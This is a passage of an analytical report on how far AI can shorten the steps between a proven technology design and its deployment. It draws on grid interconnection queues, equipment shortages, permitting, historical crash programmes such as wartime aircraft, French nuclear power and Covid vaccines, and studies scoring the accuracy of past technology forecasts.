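A more direct test suggests that AI systems have trouble even getting from a simulation to a physical sample. For its *Material Discovery Bench*, the start-up Discovered Materials asked seven AI models to find new insulating materials that would carry heat out of computer chips. All seven found candidates that worked in simulation, and the best averaged four per run, but only one candidate across all the models had a plausible recipe for making it. Newer models have since replaced the best ones tested and may do better. The company is now trying to make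 the candidates in its own laboratory.

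## Which steps AI can shorten when existing infrastructure is involved

After engineers prove that a design works, someone still has to win approval for it, build it and connect it to the systems it depends on. The three views also differ on how fast this work can go. Narayanan and Kapoor expect institutions to set its pace, while Binder expects robots to do most of it quickly. On the third view, its pace depends on how much existing infrastructure the technology needs.

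The electricity grid is a good test, because many of the promised technologies either supply electricity or use a lot of it, and because grid operators have already begun to use AI and other automation. The steps between a proven design and routine operation look like this:

| Step | What AI and other software have sped up | What still takes physical or legal time |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed design | Writing code, running simulations, screening materials | Testing real parts |
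| Permits and safety certification | Some paperwork, by an unknown amount | Hearings, appeals, test programmes |
| Supply chain | No visible effect on delivery times | Factory capacity |
| Construction | No clear effect on power projects | Site work, new power lines |
| Connection | First round of studies, from over two years to about 90 days at one operator | Later studies, upgrades to the network |
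| Staff training and early operation | Spotting faults in equipment | Practice, and thousands of hours of running |

AI can help staff run a plant. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* describes tools that monitor transformers and other equipment to reduce unexpected failures. But the agency's survey of energy companies found that a lack of digital skills was the biggest barrier to using AI more, so staff need some training to use these tools. AI also can't shorten the roughly 10,000 hours that a large plant has to run before it reaches TRL 9.

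### A 12-year project

Suppose a power project spends three years on design, two on licensing, five on construction and two on commissioning (testing the finished plant and bringing it into service). Each step starts when the one before it ends.

| Step | Original years | Design ten times faster | Everything else halved too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Licensing | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Construction | 5 | 5 | 2.5 |
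| Commissioning | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 12 | 9.3 | 4.8 |

Making design ten times faster cuts the total time by less than a quarter, and even instant design would leave nine years of other steps. To finish in under five years, the developer also has to halve the time each of those steps takes.

The general rule is known in computing as Amdahl's law. If a share p of a project's duration becomes s times faster, the whole project becomes

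1/((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. Here p is 1/4 and s is 10, so the project speeds up by a factor of only 1.29. However large s gets, the factor can't exceed 1.33.

Real projects save time by overlapping some steps, but a faster schedule can put something new on the critical path. Say the plant needs a transformer that takes four years to arrive, and the developer orders it when the design is finished. In the original schedule, it arrives three years before construction ends. In the fastest schedule, it arrives six months after everything else is ready, and the project takes 5.3 years. Ordering it on the first day would only shorten the project to five years.

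The example understates how much time AI could save, because it treats the steps as independent. Engineers with more design capacity could use it to make a plant easier to build, for instance by moving work from the site to a factory. That would shorten construction as well.

### Connecting to the grid

Before a new power plant can connect to the American grid, the grid operator usually studies how the plant would affect the network and which upgrades it would require. The developer then signs a connection agreement, and the owner of the power lines builds the upgrades.

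According to the latest Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory figures, reported by the American Public Power Association, 2,061 gigawatts (GW) of plants and batteries are waiting to connect to the grid, down from a peak of nearly 2,600 GW at the end of 2023. In 2025 the median project took well over three years to get an agreement and more than five to start operating. Of the capacity that developers applied to connect between 2000 and 2020, only 13% was running by the end of 2025. So a plant that applied on the day someone made a five-year promise would probably miss the deadline, even if it used technology that has worked for decades.

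Software has shortened one part of this process, the connection study. David Rosner, a member of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), wrote to six grid operators about a program that took ten days to reproduce a large study that had originally taken nearly two years of manual work. The results were largely similar.

That was a rerun of an old study, but MISO, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, has since used the program on new ones. Campbell, Gramlich and colleagues (2026) found in *Generator Interconnection Interim Progress Report* that MISO finished the first phase of studies for its 2023 group of projects in about 90 days, compared with more than two years for earlier groups. The software may not explain the whole reduction, since the 2023 group had fewer than half as many projects as the one before. The software chooses network upgrades by following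 written engineering rules, so it is closer to ordinary automation than to the AI systems behind most five-year promises.

The whole process should take MISO about a year, but it has still been taking three to four. In April, RTO Insider's *MISO Pushes Interconnection Queue Timelines Back Again* (2026) reported further delays for three groups of projects, including the 2023 group. Some developers withdraw when they see their share of the upgrade costs, and MISO then has to restudy the remaining projects. Customers also worry that errors in the quick first phase will cause delays later. Campbell and colleagues concluded in June that there was "not yet strong evidence that interconnection speed has improved".

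According to Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026), projects that started operating in the first half of 2026 had waited a median of 4.8 years, down from 5.5 years in 2025. But a typical project in this group applied in about 2021, before operators had the new software, so the drop is weak evidence that AI shortens the wait.

PJM, whose grid serves 67 million people from New Jersey to Illinois, is trying an AI tool from Google's Tapestry project to review applications from new generation projects. In April, PJM (2026) expected the tool to shorten studies. In August, PJM's *Over 700 New Generation Projects Accepted Into First Cycle* (2026) reported that PJM was still evaluating the tool's effect. The applications include fusion for the first time, and PJM expects to finish this round in 2028.

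PJM has 51 GW of projects with signed interconnection agreements, but state permits and equipment shortages are slowing many of them, and developers aren't building others at all. Energy-Storage.news' *PJM awards interconnection agreements to 23 BESS resources* reports that PJM connected about 2.1 GW of new generating capacity in 2025.

MISO attributes about 40% of project delays at this stage to the owners of power lines, 18% to regulation, 11% to contracts to sell the power, and 8% to supply chains, in a breakdown that Campbell and colleagues reproduce. AI might help with the contracts, but most of the rest depends on construction or on someone else's decision.

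AI could save more time by making some construction unnecessary. California's grid operator has made room for about 21 GW of extra capacity with automatic systems that detect and correct specific problems on the network. These systems don't need AI, but the IEA expects AI to help operators get more out of existing lines in similar ways. California's operator is beginning to find its systems too complex, but building new lines is slow. Five that MISO and its neighbour SPP have planned together are due between 2031 and 2034.

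### Transformers and turbines

A power plant needs a large transformer to raise the voltage of its output for the grid. Wood Mackenzie's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market* puts the average wait for a transformer at about 50 weeks in 2021 and 120 weeks in 2024. By the second quarter of 2025, the wait for the type that power plants use averaged 144 weeks, according to Power Magazine. In May 2026, pv magazine reported waits of up to four years for high-capacity units, but that figure is a maximum, while the earlier ones are averages.

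Gas turbines are as hard to get. Turbomachinery Magazine (2026) reports that GE Vernova expected to be producing 20 GW a year by the third quarter of 2026. Its orders and reservations came to 116 GW, almost six years of production at that rate. Jaffe (2026) reports that deliveries now extend to 2031. Siemens Energy has no free production slots until its 2028 financial year, and those for 2029 and 2030 are filling quickly, according to S&P Global.

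These waits have grown while AI was improving fast, partly because AI data centres need the same equipment as everyone else. So far, the AI boom has probably lengthened this step for other projects, including any fusion plant that needs a transformer.

More factories would shorten the wait, but manufacturers are expanding cautiously. GE Vernova aims to produce 30 GW a year by 2030, an increase of only 50% in about four years. currentclimatedp reports in *The IEA Weighs in* that manufacturers generally expect to enlarge existing plants and build few new ones.

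Davidson and Hadshar, by contrast, expect robot factories to double in about a year. They assume far more capable robots than anyone has now, so GE Vernova's plans don't refute that forecast. But the plans show that a full order book doesn't guarantee rapid expansion. An owner who fears the boom will end may let orders queue rather than risk building a factory that later sits empty, and cheaper labour wouldn't remove that fear.

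### Permits and certification

A government can shorten legal delays by changing its rules, with or without AI. In July 2025 FERC let MISO fast-track power plants that state regulators consider urgent. The first ten projects are due to start operating between January 2027 and August 2028, roughly one and a half to three years after they applied. Texas, which has its own connection rules, has no backlog of connection studies, but plants there are more likely to have to cut their output when lines are full.

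MISO studies fast-lane projects separately from those in the ordinary queue, so both groups may be relying on the same transmission capacity. A rule that gets one plant running within five years may therefore delay others, which matters if the promise covers many plants.

Local consent is harder to speed up. Between 2018 and 2023, developers cancelled at least 30% of large American wind and solar projects while seeking approval for a site, largely because of community opposition and local rules. AI can help developers write applications, but it can also help opponents write objections.

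Safety certification depends on tests as well as documents. Regulators around the world grounded Boeing's 737 MAX airliner in March 2019, after two crashes in which flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing said in May that it had finished correcting the software, but the US Federal Aviation Administration did not clear the aircraft to fly again until November 2020, 18 months later.

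Some of the 18 months went to more engineering, because government pilots found another fault in June 2019. The regulator also had to review the changes, test the aircraft in flight and decide what new training pilots needed. AI that wrote the first correction in a day would have saved little of that time, though AI that found the second fault sooner might have saved more.

### Replacing equipment that still works

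Even after a new technology is approved and available, adoption is slow if it replaces long-lasting equipment. Suppose a type of equipment lasts L years, its ages are evenly spread, and owners replace it only when it wears out. Then 1/L of the stock comes up for replacement each year. Over five years, that is a third of the stock for equipment that lasts 15 years, but only 12.5% for power stations that last 40 years.

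A new kind of power station could replace at most 12.5% of the stock in five years, and only if it were on sale from the first day and won every order. If it reached the market after three years, it could replace at most 5% by the end of the fifth. It could also compete to supply new capacity. If demand grew 2% a year, the country would need about 10% more capacity after five years.

Owners can also retire equipment early, which saves money when the full cost of a new asset, including construction, is lower than the cost of keeping the old one running. The price they paid for the old asset doesn't matter, since scrapping it won't bring that money back.

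Suppose an old power plant costs $35 per megawatt-hour to run, while the full cost of building and running another like it is $70. A new kind of plant with a full cost of $50 should win the orders for additional capacity. But an owner who replaced the old plant with the new kind would pay $15 more per megawatt-hour. Replacing the old plant early would save money only if the new one's full cost were below $35. For the same reason, owners kept old factories in use after electric motors arrived.

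An expensive repair, a stricter pollution rule or a shortage of grid connections can lead owners to retire an old power plant sooner. Connections matter because the grid operators MISO, PJM and SPP let developers put a new plant where an old one is retiring without going through the whole connection queue, provided it doesn't harm the network. The connection may therefore be worth more than the old plant itself. But a shortage of electricity gives owners a reason to keep old plants, because it raises the income from them.

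### Building outside the existing system

The main counterargument is that builders can avoid the existing system by generating power on site, choosing new locations or moving to places with permissive rules. AI data centres are the best current test, because their owners have plenty of money and are in a hurry. Fortune (2026) reported in September that companies typically ask for power within two years, but in some regions they have to wait as long as seven (Majkut, Garcia and Gilchrist, *Large Load Reform*).

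Many data centre developers have decided not to wait for a grid connection. Some choose off-grid data centres, which Troutman (2026) describes as running entirely on their own power systems, while others generate their own power until they can connect. In February 2026, Cleanview's *Bypassing the Grid* counted 46 American data centres, with a combined capacity of 56 GW, whose developers planned to build their own power plants.

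An August article in Fortune (2026) describes two very large projects in West Texas: an 8,000-acre Amazon site and a gas plant that Chevron is building for Microsoft. Together they could generate more than 10 GW, enough to power New York City on a hot summer day.

Plans are far ahead of construction, however. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026) reports that only 2 GW of on-site gas power was operating at data centres worldwide in March. Developers planned about 114 GW more, of which around 7.5 GW was under construction. Kauf (2026), in *Key questions on energy and AI*, gives a smaller total of 47 GW for the United States. Satellite images show that about a fifth of the American projects have started clearing land or building. The IEA expects on-site gas to supply between 15 and 27 GW by 2030.

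Large construction projects can move fast. Using satellite tracking, the IEA found that the capacity of specialised AI data centres more than tripled in 18 months. However, the builders are repeating designs that already work.

Leaving the grid also increases a project's need for scarce equipment. The IEA estimates that a data centre with no outside supply must build 30 to 70% more capacity than it uses, to cover breakdowns and sudden changes in demand. A 1 GW site would need 1.3 to 1.7 GW of generators, many from the manufacturers with the long waiting lists, so the agency doubts that on-site power is faster when many developers try it at once.

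Most data centres still prefer the grid, and S&P Global quotes an industry view that on-site power is a bridge until they can connect. Some accept a provisional connection, and in June 2026 FERC pressed six grid operators to offer more services to customers who can reduce their demand when the network is short of power. New sites also aren't very remote. Kauf reports that 19 of the 21 big AI data centres now being built in the country are within 65 km of a city of at least 100,000 people.

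Permissive places can also become less permissive. By March 2025, local opposition had delayed $64 billion of American data centre projects, according to research that Troutman cites. Texas had more planned on-site gas capacity than any other state, but in 2026 its governor announced a pause in data centre approvals. Binder may still be right that some place would allow a robot economy, but a developer with a five-year deadline needs the same government to keep allowing the project until it is finished.

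A fusion company could also avoid the connection queue by selling electricity directly to a data centre next door. It would still need a licence, scarce electrical equipment and a working reactor, whereas data centre developers can buy gas turbines, a technology that has worked for decades. A plant that never connected to the grid also wouldn't fulfil Wright's promise of fusion "on the electric grid".

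## Crash programmes and other fast transitions

A determined government can remove many of the delays in approving, supplying and connecting a new plant, for example by waiving a permit or paying a factory to expand before it has customers. People who believe five-year claims often cite cases where governments did this, especially the Second World War and the race for a Covid vaccine. Whether those cases are a fair guide depends on how developed each technology was when the crash programme began.

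### Ten fast transitions and a reply

Most researchers describe energy transitions as slow, often taking decades or centuries. In *How long will it take?* (2016), Sovacool argues that the evidence doesn't always support this view. In *The history and politics of energy transitions*, published the same year, he lists ten fast transitions that together affected almost a billion people. The right-hand column draws on his accounts and those of his critics.

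| Transition | Years from 1% to 25% of the market | What made it easier |
|---|---|---|
| Flex-fuel cars, Brazil | 1 | The figure counts new sales only |
| Oil, Kuwait | 2 | A tiny population and a giant oil field |
| Gas stoves, Indonesia | 3 | The government gave the stoves away |
| Combined heat and power, Denmark | 3 | Heating networks already existed |
| Efficient lighting, Sweden | 7 | The state bought almost 30,000 units in a pilot phase |
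| Improved cookstoves, China | 8 | Villagers could build them |
| Natural gas, Netherlands | 10 | A giant gas field and help for coal miners |
| Nuclear power, France | 11 | One state utility and standard designs |
| Coal phase-out, Ontario | 11 (from 25% to zero) | More than $21 billion for cleaner sources |
| Air conditioning, US | 16 | Window units fitted existing homes |

Indonesia is the best example of how fast political will and money can spread a technology. From 2007 to 2009 the number of gas stoves there rose from 3 million to 43.3 million. The government gave households a stove and a first cylinder of gas, and cut the subsidy on the kerosene they had been burning.

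Grubler, Wilson and Nemet replied in *Apples, oranges, and consistent comparisons of the temporal dynamics of energy transitions* (2016) that Sovacool was comparing unlike things. Sales can change quickly, but the stock of equipment in use takes years to change. In Brazil, flex-fuel cars, which run on petrol or ethanol, made up about 90% of new sales in 2009. But in 2010 they were only 40% of registered cars, and ethanol supplied just 18% of the energy used in road transport. When American rules required catalytic converters, every new car had one within a year, but it took ten years for 80% of the country's cars to have them.

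Grubler and colleagues also object that Sovacool stopped counting at 25% of the market, whereas the older studies went to 50%, and they double his durations to compensate. That correction is too large. On a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, going from 1% to 25% takes about three quarters as long as going from 1% to 50% (ln 33 divided by ln 99), so the multiplier should be about 1.3. If Brazil and Kuwait are left out, as they are in Grubler and colleagues' calculation, the remaining cases would take 4 to 21 years instead of 6 to 32, and Indonesia and Denmark would still finish within five years.

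Their main objection survives the arithmetic. Most of the fast cases replaced one device or fuel with another, in a small market or with a technology that other countries had already developed. Changes that involve more of the surrounding system take longer, as their figures for transport show:

| Change | Growth duration, US | Growth duration, USSR |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing steam locomotives | 12 years | 13 years |
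| Upgrading railway track | 26 years | 27 years |
| Building the railway network | 54 years | 37 years |
| Building all transport infrastructure | 80 years | 80 years |

The Soviet government could command resources in a way that no American government could, yet most transitions took nearly the same time in both countries. The Soviet Union built its railways faster, but it also built them later and could copy what had worked elsewhere.

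A large enough subsidy can still speed up the adoption of a technology that already exists. Grubler and colleagues cite a 1968 study by the economist Edwin Mansfield, which found that industrial innovations spread faster when they were more profitable and cost less to install. An innovation that cost twice as much up front had to be 2.3 times as profitable to spread at the same speed.

Sovacool's examples leave out the formative phase, which averaged 22 years in Bento and Wilson's data. Grubler and colleagues concede that extreme demand, as in wartime, might shorten it.

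In their rejoinder, *Further reflections on the temporality of energy transitions*, Sovacool and Geels (2016) called on researchers to study how speed varies between the parts and scales of an energy system, and how falling costs and better technology accelerate diffusion. Sovacool had already accepted that the measured length of a transition depends heavily on when the count begins. By his reckoning, Brazil's switch to flex-fuel cars took one year from the start of the national programme, more than 20 from the first such vehicle, or more than 80 from the first Brazilian engine able to burn ethanol.

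Later work mostly examines why transitions accelerate. *The acceleration of low-carbon transitions* (Sovacool, Geels and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that several low-carbon transitions are now speeding up. One cause is weak opposition. *Historical energy transitions* (Fouquet, 2016) identifies the reaction of declining industries as a crucial source of delay. According to *The Politics of Accelerating Low-Carbon Transitions* (Roberts, Geels and colleagues, 2018), the Dutch coal industry was already ailing, and the government gave coal companies key positions in the new gas industry.

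Scale remains the sceptics' best argument. *How Did We Do That?* (2020) quotes the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's 2018 finding that rapid change had happened in specific sectors and technologies, but never at the scale needed to limit global warming to 1.5°C. Speculative technologies face a more basic problem, because all ten of Sovacool's transitions began with something that already worked.

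### American aircraft in the Second World War

In May 1940 President Franklin Roosevelt called for 50,000 military aircraft, about as many planes as the United States had built since the Wright brothers' first flight. American factories had made 921 warplanes in 1939. In 1944 they made 96,318, according to Smithsonian magazine's *300,000 Airplanes*.

That is a 105-fold increase in five years, or a doubling every nine months. This is slightly faster than the pace Davidson and Hadshar expect of robot factories, and human workers achieved it with 1940s machine tools. But the aircraft industry could grow this fast because it drew on the rest of the economy. Airframe makers employed 59,000 people in 1940 and 939,000 in 1943, and car companies built more than half of the wartime engines.

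The first year was disappointing. A hundred days after Roosevelt's speech, the government had ordered only 343 aircraft, while Congress debated tax and profit rules. *Production Planning and Organization*, a chapter of the Army Air Forces' official history, gives a tentative target of 12,899 military planes for the nine months to April 1941, but factories delivered 6,933. At the end of March 1941, the main striking force had 38 modern aircraft fit for combat.

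*Expansion of Aircraft Production*, another chapter of the same history, attributes the later surge in production largely to factories built in 1940 and 1941. Britain and France had started the expansion even earlier, with large orders from 1938. Experienced companies also built most of the planes; Air Force Magazine's *Who Built the Airplanes?* (2009) calculates that 11 established aircraft makers accounted for 77% of them.

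The US government paid for most of the new plants and owned about 90% of the industry's capacity by the end of the war. It suspended a cap on profits and let companies write off new factories over five years instead of 20. But the rush hurt productivity, which fell by 3.7% a year across manufacturing between 1941 and 1944, according to *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*. Aircraft plants did better. Ilzetzki's *Learning by necessity* finds that rising orders made their production lines more productive, mainly where capacity was tight.

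Every type of aircraft the Army Air Forces flew in the war was already in production or development before the attack on Pearl Harbor, according to *AAF Aircraft of World War II*. A new combat plane rarely took less than three years from conception to use, and often took five or more. That pace would satisfy many five-year promises, but it applied to new models of a machine engineers had been building for decades. Jet propulsion, which was a new technology, mattered to American air power mainly after the war.

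### Nuclear power in France and gas in Britain

In 1974, after the oil crisis, the French prime minister Pierre Messmer announced a plan for 80 nuclear plants by 1985 and 170 by 2000. France built 56 reactors in around 15 years, between 1974 and 1989. This was far fewer than planned, but still one of the fastest nuclear expansions in history. Chatham House, a British think tank, describes the shift as entirely driven by government.

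Sovacool reports that nuclear power supplied 4% of French electricity in 1970, 10% in 1978 and almost 40% in 1982. His table dates the transition from 1974, but the share had already passed 1% by then, so some of the 11 years he counts must have come before the plan.

Even in this programme, a promise of power within five years from a plant not yet started would have been wrong. Work on three plants, at Tricastin, Gravelines and Dampierre, began soon after Messmer's announcement, and the first of their reactors supplied the grid in March 1980, six years later. The 10% share of 1978 came from reactors that the state-owned utility, EDF, had begun building before the announcement.

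The reactors were a proven type. The French manufacturer Framatome built them under licence from the American company Westinghouse, whose reactors had supplied electricity in the United States since the early 1960s. EDF borrowed heavily to pay for them, and the government adopted the plan without a vote in parliament.

Britain made two rapid switches to gas. The first was in homes, which until the 1960s used town gas, made mainly from coal at local works. Companies found natural gas under the North Sea in 1965, and between 1967 and 1977 the state-owned gas industry converted the whole country, district by district. Natural gas needs different burners, so fitters had to adapt or replace the cookers, fires and boilers of more than 13 million customers. The industry paid for the work, and households could not keep the old gas. American homes had burned natural gas for decades, so the technology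 was already proven and the difficulty was logistical.

Sovacool nevertheless counts Britain as a country that failed to match the Dutch switch to gas, because he compares national energy supplies and British power stations went on burning coal. Gas's share of British electricity then rose from about 1% in 1990 to nearly 40% in 2000, passing a fifth within about five years of the first modern gas plant's opening in 1991.

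Private companies made that second switch without a single buyer directing it. After the government had privatised the electricity industry and Europe had lifted its restriction on burning gas in power stations, they chose gas because the plants were cheap and quick to build. The switch is the best precedent here for a five-year promise about electricity supply, but combined-cycle gas plants had already taken 26 years to get from prototype to first commercial use in Britain.

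### Covid vaccines

The US government announced Operation Warp Speed in May 2020, aiming to have 300 million doses of Covid vaccine by January 2021. The first vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech, received emergency authorisation on 11 December 2020, 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. New vaccines had usually taken many years to develop.

Most of the time saved came from doing steps in parallel. Companies started large trials before they had finished analysing small ones, and they made doses before they knew whether the vaccine worked. The government spent billions of dollars on this, knowing it might have to throw the doses away. It also supported six vaccines at once. Only two had authorisation by January, and two of the others never received it in the United States. Pfizer took no federal money for development, but it had an advance order worth almost $2 billion.

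Regulators relaxed paperwork requirements more than testing requirements. Emergency authorisation required about two months of safety data after vaccination, less than a normal approval requires, but Pfizer's main trial still enrolled about 44,000 people. The trial produced a result quickly because infections were common and the vaccine worked very well. Of the 170 Covid cases in the final analysis, 162 were in the placebo group. This supports Amodei's argument that better medicines would get through trials faster, although a trial for a rare or slowly developing disease would have had fewer cases to count.

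Most of the invention happened before those 11 months. The first two vaccines both used messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein. In 1990 researchers showed that injecting mRNA into mice could make their cells produce a protein. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman published a way to stop mRNA from provoking a harmful immune reaction. Other teams developed the fatty particles that carry mRNA into cells, and research on related coronaviruses had shown which protein to target and how to stabilise it. The first authorised product came 30 years after the mouse experiment.

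Of the five cases, mRNA vaccines are the closest to a speculative technology. No regulator had approved one for people before 2020, although companies had tested several in small trials. The crash programme therefore took mRNA through the last steps to market in less than a year. But a vaccine factory is small compared with a power station, and patients needed no new equipment.

Manufacturing was slower than planned. By the end of January 2021 the government had distributed about 50 million doses, a sixth of the original goal. The programme had a proven vaccine by then, and production caught up over the following months.

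### AI data centres

The boom in AI data centres since 2023 shows that private companies can also run something like a crash programme. The IEA found that capacity more than tripled in 18 months, which implies a doubling time of about 11 months, not much longer than that of wartime aircraft. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI installed 100,000 AI processors in Memphis, Tennessee, in 122 days, by its own account.

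Companies had been building large data centres for about two decades, and they could order the processors from an existing supplier. xAI saved more time by using an empty factory. It also ran gas turbines there before the county issued an air permit, relying on a disputed exemption for temporary equipment.

Several rival buyers, each afraid of falling behind, drove the AI construction boom in place of a determined government. They committed the money before anyone knew whether AI would earn it back, so the speed of construction is not evidence that the investment will pay off. The boom could slow abruptly if lenders or shareholders lost confidence.

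### Programmes that missed their dates

These five cases are famous partly because they succeeded. Proven designs, determined buyers, early funding and relaxed rules recur among them, but programmes with some of the same advantages have failed.

In 1971 President Richard Nixon committed the United States to demonstrating a commercial-type breeder reactor by 1980. The project, at Clinch River in Tennessee, ran into rising costs and a long dispute over whether its plutonium would help other countries build bombs. President Jimmy Carter tried to cancel it, and his successor revived it. Congress ended the funding in 1983, after the government and utilities had spent more than $1 billion, and the reactor was never built.

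The American synthetic fuels programme depended on a high oil price. In 1980 Congress created a corporation to support plants that made fuel from coal and oil shale, with a national goal of 500,000 barrels a day by 1987. Part of the technology already worked, since South Africa had been making petrol from coal since 1955. But the price of oil collapsed, synthetic fuel could not compete, and Congress closed the corporation in 1986 after it had supported only a handful of projects.

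France provides a better-controlled comparison. While EDF was building its standard reactors, it also led a group of European utilities that built Superphénix, a breeder reactor nearly five times as powerful as the French prototype before it. The government was just as determined to see it built, and the money was available. Construction began in 1976 and the plant started supplying the grid in 1986, but leaks and other faults kept it idle for long periods. By the time it last ran, in 1996, it had produced less than a tenth of the electricity it could have generated at full power.

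| Programme | Technology at the start | Buyer | Money before proof | Rules relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US aircraft | In use | Government | Yes | Profit and tax rules |
| French standard reactors | In use abroad | State utility | Little left to prove | No parliamentary vote |
| British gas in homes | In use abroad | State monopoly | Little left to prove | Conversion was compulsory |
| British gas power | In use abroad | Private companies | Little left to prove | Limit on gas lifted |
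| Covid vaccines | In early human trials | Governments | Yes | Emergency authorisation |
| AI data centres | In use | Rival companies | Yes, on future revenue | Some local permits |
| Clinch River | Small prototypes | Commitment wavered | Yes | None decisive |
| Synthetic fuels | Partly in use | Lost when oil fell | Yes | None decisive |
| Superphénix | One smaller French prototype | Utilities | Yes | None decisive |

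Whether the technology was already proven distinguishes the successes from the failures better than any other condition, though vaccines are a partial exception. Proven technology wasn't enough on its own, because someone also had to want the product at its actual price, as the collapse of synthetic fuels shows. Having a single buyer wasn't essential, and early funding mattered most when some of the technology still had to be proven. These nine cases show that enthusiasm and funding are poor substitutes for a working design, but they were hand-picked and can't supply a base rate.

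### Crash programmes for unproven technologies

The strongest counterexample is the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb. Its scientists produced the first controlled nuclear chain reaction in December 1942 and tested a bomb in July 1945. They pursued several ways of making the explosive material in parallel because nobody knew which would work. A crash programme can therefore turn a speculative technology into a working device within five years.

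Unlike the atomic bomb, nuclear power had to be cheap, run reliably for decades and win customers from existing sources of electricity. The first large nuclear power stations opened only in the second half of the 1950s. If a government will pay for several competing designs, a promise of a first demonstration is therefore much more plausible than a promise of commercial use by the same date.

AI could help most by producing the proven design that these programmes needed at the start. If it did so for a fusion reactor in 2028, a government could then try to repeat France's programme. The French reactors took six years from announcement to first power, so the fusion reactors would start up in 2034 unless AI or robots also shortened construction. To meet a December 2031 deadline, the builders would have to finish in about half the time France needed for a reactor it already knew how to build.

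## How accurate past technology forecasts have been

A government that wanted to repeat France's nuclear programme with fusion reactors would first have to rely on a forecast of when a design will work. People who expect AI to compress integration into a few years depend most on forecasts, because their timetables start from predicted advances in AI, while people who expect integration to take decades rely more on records of past technologies. The two groups therefore disagree about how much a confident promise should count as evidence. Several researchers have tested this by comparing old forecasts with what happened.

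### Scoring old forecasts

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts rate each forecast on a five-point scale. About 45% of the forecasts had an average rating of "okay" or better, which meant that the innovation had materialised. The experts gave some of their best ratings to the forecast that businesses would use computers everywhere, and some of their worst to human hibernation.

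In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, Muehlhauser (2016) notes that Kahn and Wiener said they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the forecasts. He thinks they expected that share to come true, though he admits the wording is ambiguous. If he is right, they expected about twice as many successes as they got.

About 80% of the 1967 forecasts in computers and communication were correct, but in every other field fewer than half were. Albright attributes the difference to computers already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967, which gave forecasters a trend to extend.

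In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) also checked the dates. They allowed a five-year forecast to be off by up to 18 months in either direction. Mullins, a co-author who later reused this rule, puts the sample at 300 forecasts. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports that about 38 to 39% of those forecasts that looked up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14% of longer ones.

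This is the most direct evidence on five-year promises, and it is fairly encouraging. The rule counts an event that came more than 18 months early as a failure, so the share that happened by the deadline may have been higher. Fye and colleagues tested nine attributes, and only the forecasting method and the length of the forecast made a significant difference. The technology's maturity was among the other seven, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). This weakens the case for discounting forecasts of speculative technologies more heavily, although a sample of 300 could easily miss a moderate effect.

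Mullins later studied forecasts of ten years or more on all subjects. She found that 36% came true within the margin and another 20% came true too early or too late. Unlike Fye and colleagues, she found no drop in accuracy as the forecast period got longer.

Both studies report that forecasters were as likely to predict a date too late as too early. But researchers can measure the error in a predicted date only after the event happens, and 187 of the 423 forecasts in Mullins's sample had not come true. The finding therefore doesn't mean that a promised technology is as likely to arrive early as late.

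The value of expertise is also uncertain. Fye and colleagues found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while methods that used numerical data were best at predicting when. In Mullins's data, experts did badly at both. Only a third of their forecasts came true at any date, and only 17% came true on time, compared with 49% of forecasts that extended numerical trends. Nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 report, though, so one unlucky panel could explain the result. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, examined predictions by Americans and found that specialists in a subject were no more accurate about it than other people.

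Kott and Perconti got much higher scores with a more generous rule. They collected 81 forecasts of military technology for the year 2020 from five works written between 1991 and 2000, one of them a novel. Ten US Army scientists judged whether each technology existed. A technology counted if a developer in any technologically developed country had built and tested a complete system, offered it for sale, or put it into experimental use. The judges could also award partial credit, and the average score was 0.76.

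| Study | Forecasts | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100, for 2000 | Judges' average rating "okay" or better | about 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | 300, up to ten years | Within 30% of the forecast period | 38–39% |
| Fye and colleagues | Same sample, over ten years | Within 30% of the forecast period | 14% |
| Mullins | 423, ten years or more | Within 30% of the forecast period | 36% |
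| Mullins | Same forecasts | Happened at any date | 56% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81, for 2020 | More than half true | 73% |
| Kott and Perconti | Same forecasts | At least half true | 81% |
| Kott and Perconti | Same forecasts | A promising direction for research | 89% |

Judging the same forecasts by a more lenient rule raises Mullins's success rate by 20 percentage points and Kott and Perconti's by 16. Deployment claims can benefit from the same leniency. Under Kott and Perconti's rule, a company that promised robots in homes within five years would be right if one model were on sale by then.

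The gap can be even wider when forecasters grade themselves. The futurist Ray Kurzweil claimed that 78% of his predictions were "dead on", according to Hines, another futurist. The software engineer Dan Luu put Kurzweil's accuracy at 7% and criticised his optimistic "rounding up" of facts. Kurzweil and Luu may not have graded exactly the same predictions, but that is unlikely to explain a difference of 71 percentage points.

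Even under the generous rule, forecasts about sensing, communication and other uses of information scored 0.87 on average, compared with 0.65 for those about weapons, vehicles and protection. This difference matches Albright's result and gives some support to the view that speed depends on the technology, because software-like products are at least easier to predict.

None of these percentages measures skill very well. Muehlhauser (2019) points out in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that forecasters can score highly by predicting only easy things, and that most old forecasts included no probability. He found it difficult to learn much even from Mullins's study, which he had commissioned.

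### From promising finding to medicine

Studies of forecasts start with whatever forecasters chose to predict. Contopoulos-Ioannidis, Ntzani and Ioannidis (2003), in *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications*, started with discoveries and followed them forward, so they could count the ones that came to nothing. They found 101 articles, published between 1979 and 1983 in six leading science journals, whose authors clearly stated that their work promised a new treatment or means of prevention. By October 2002:

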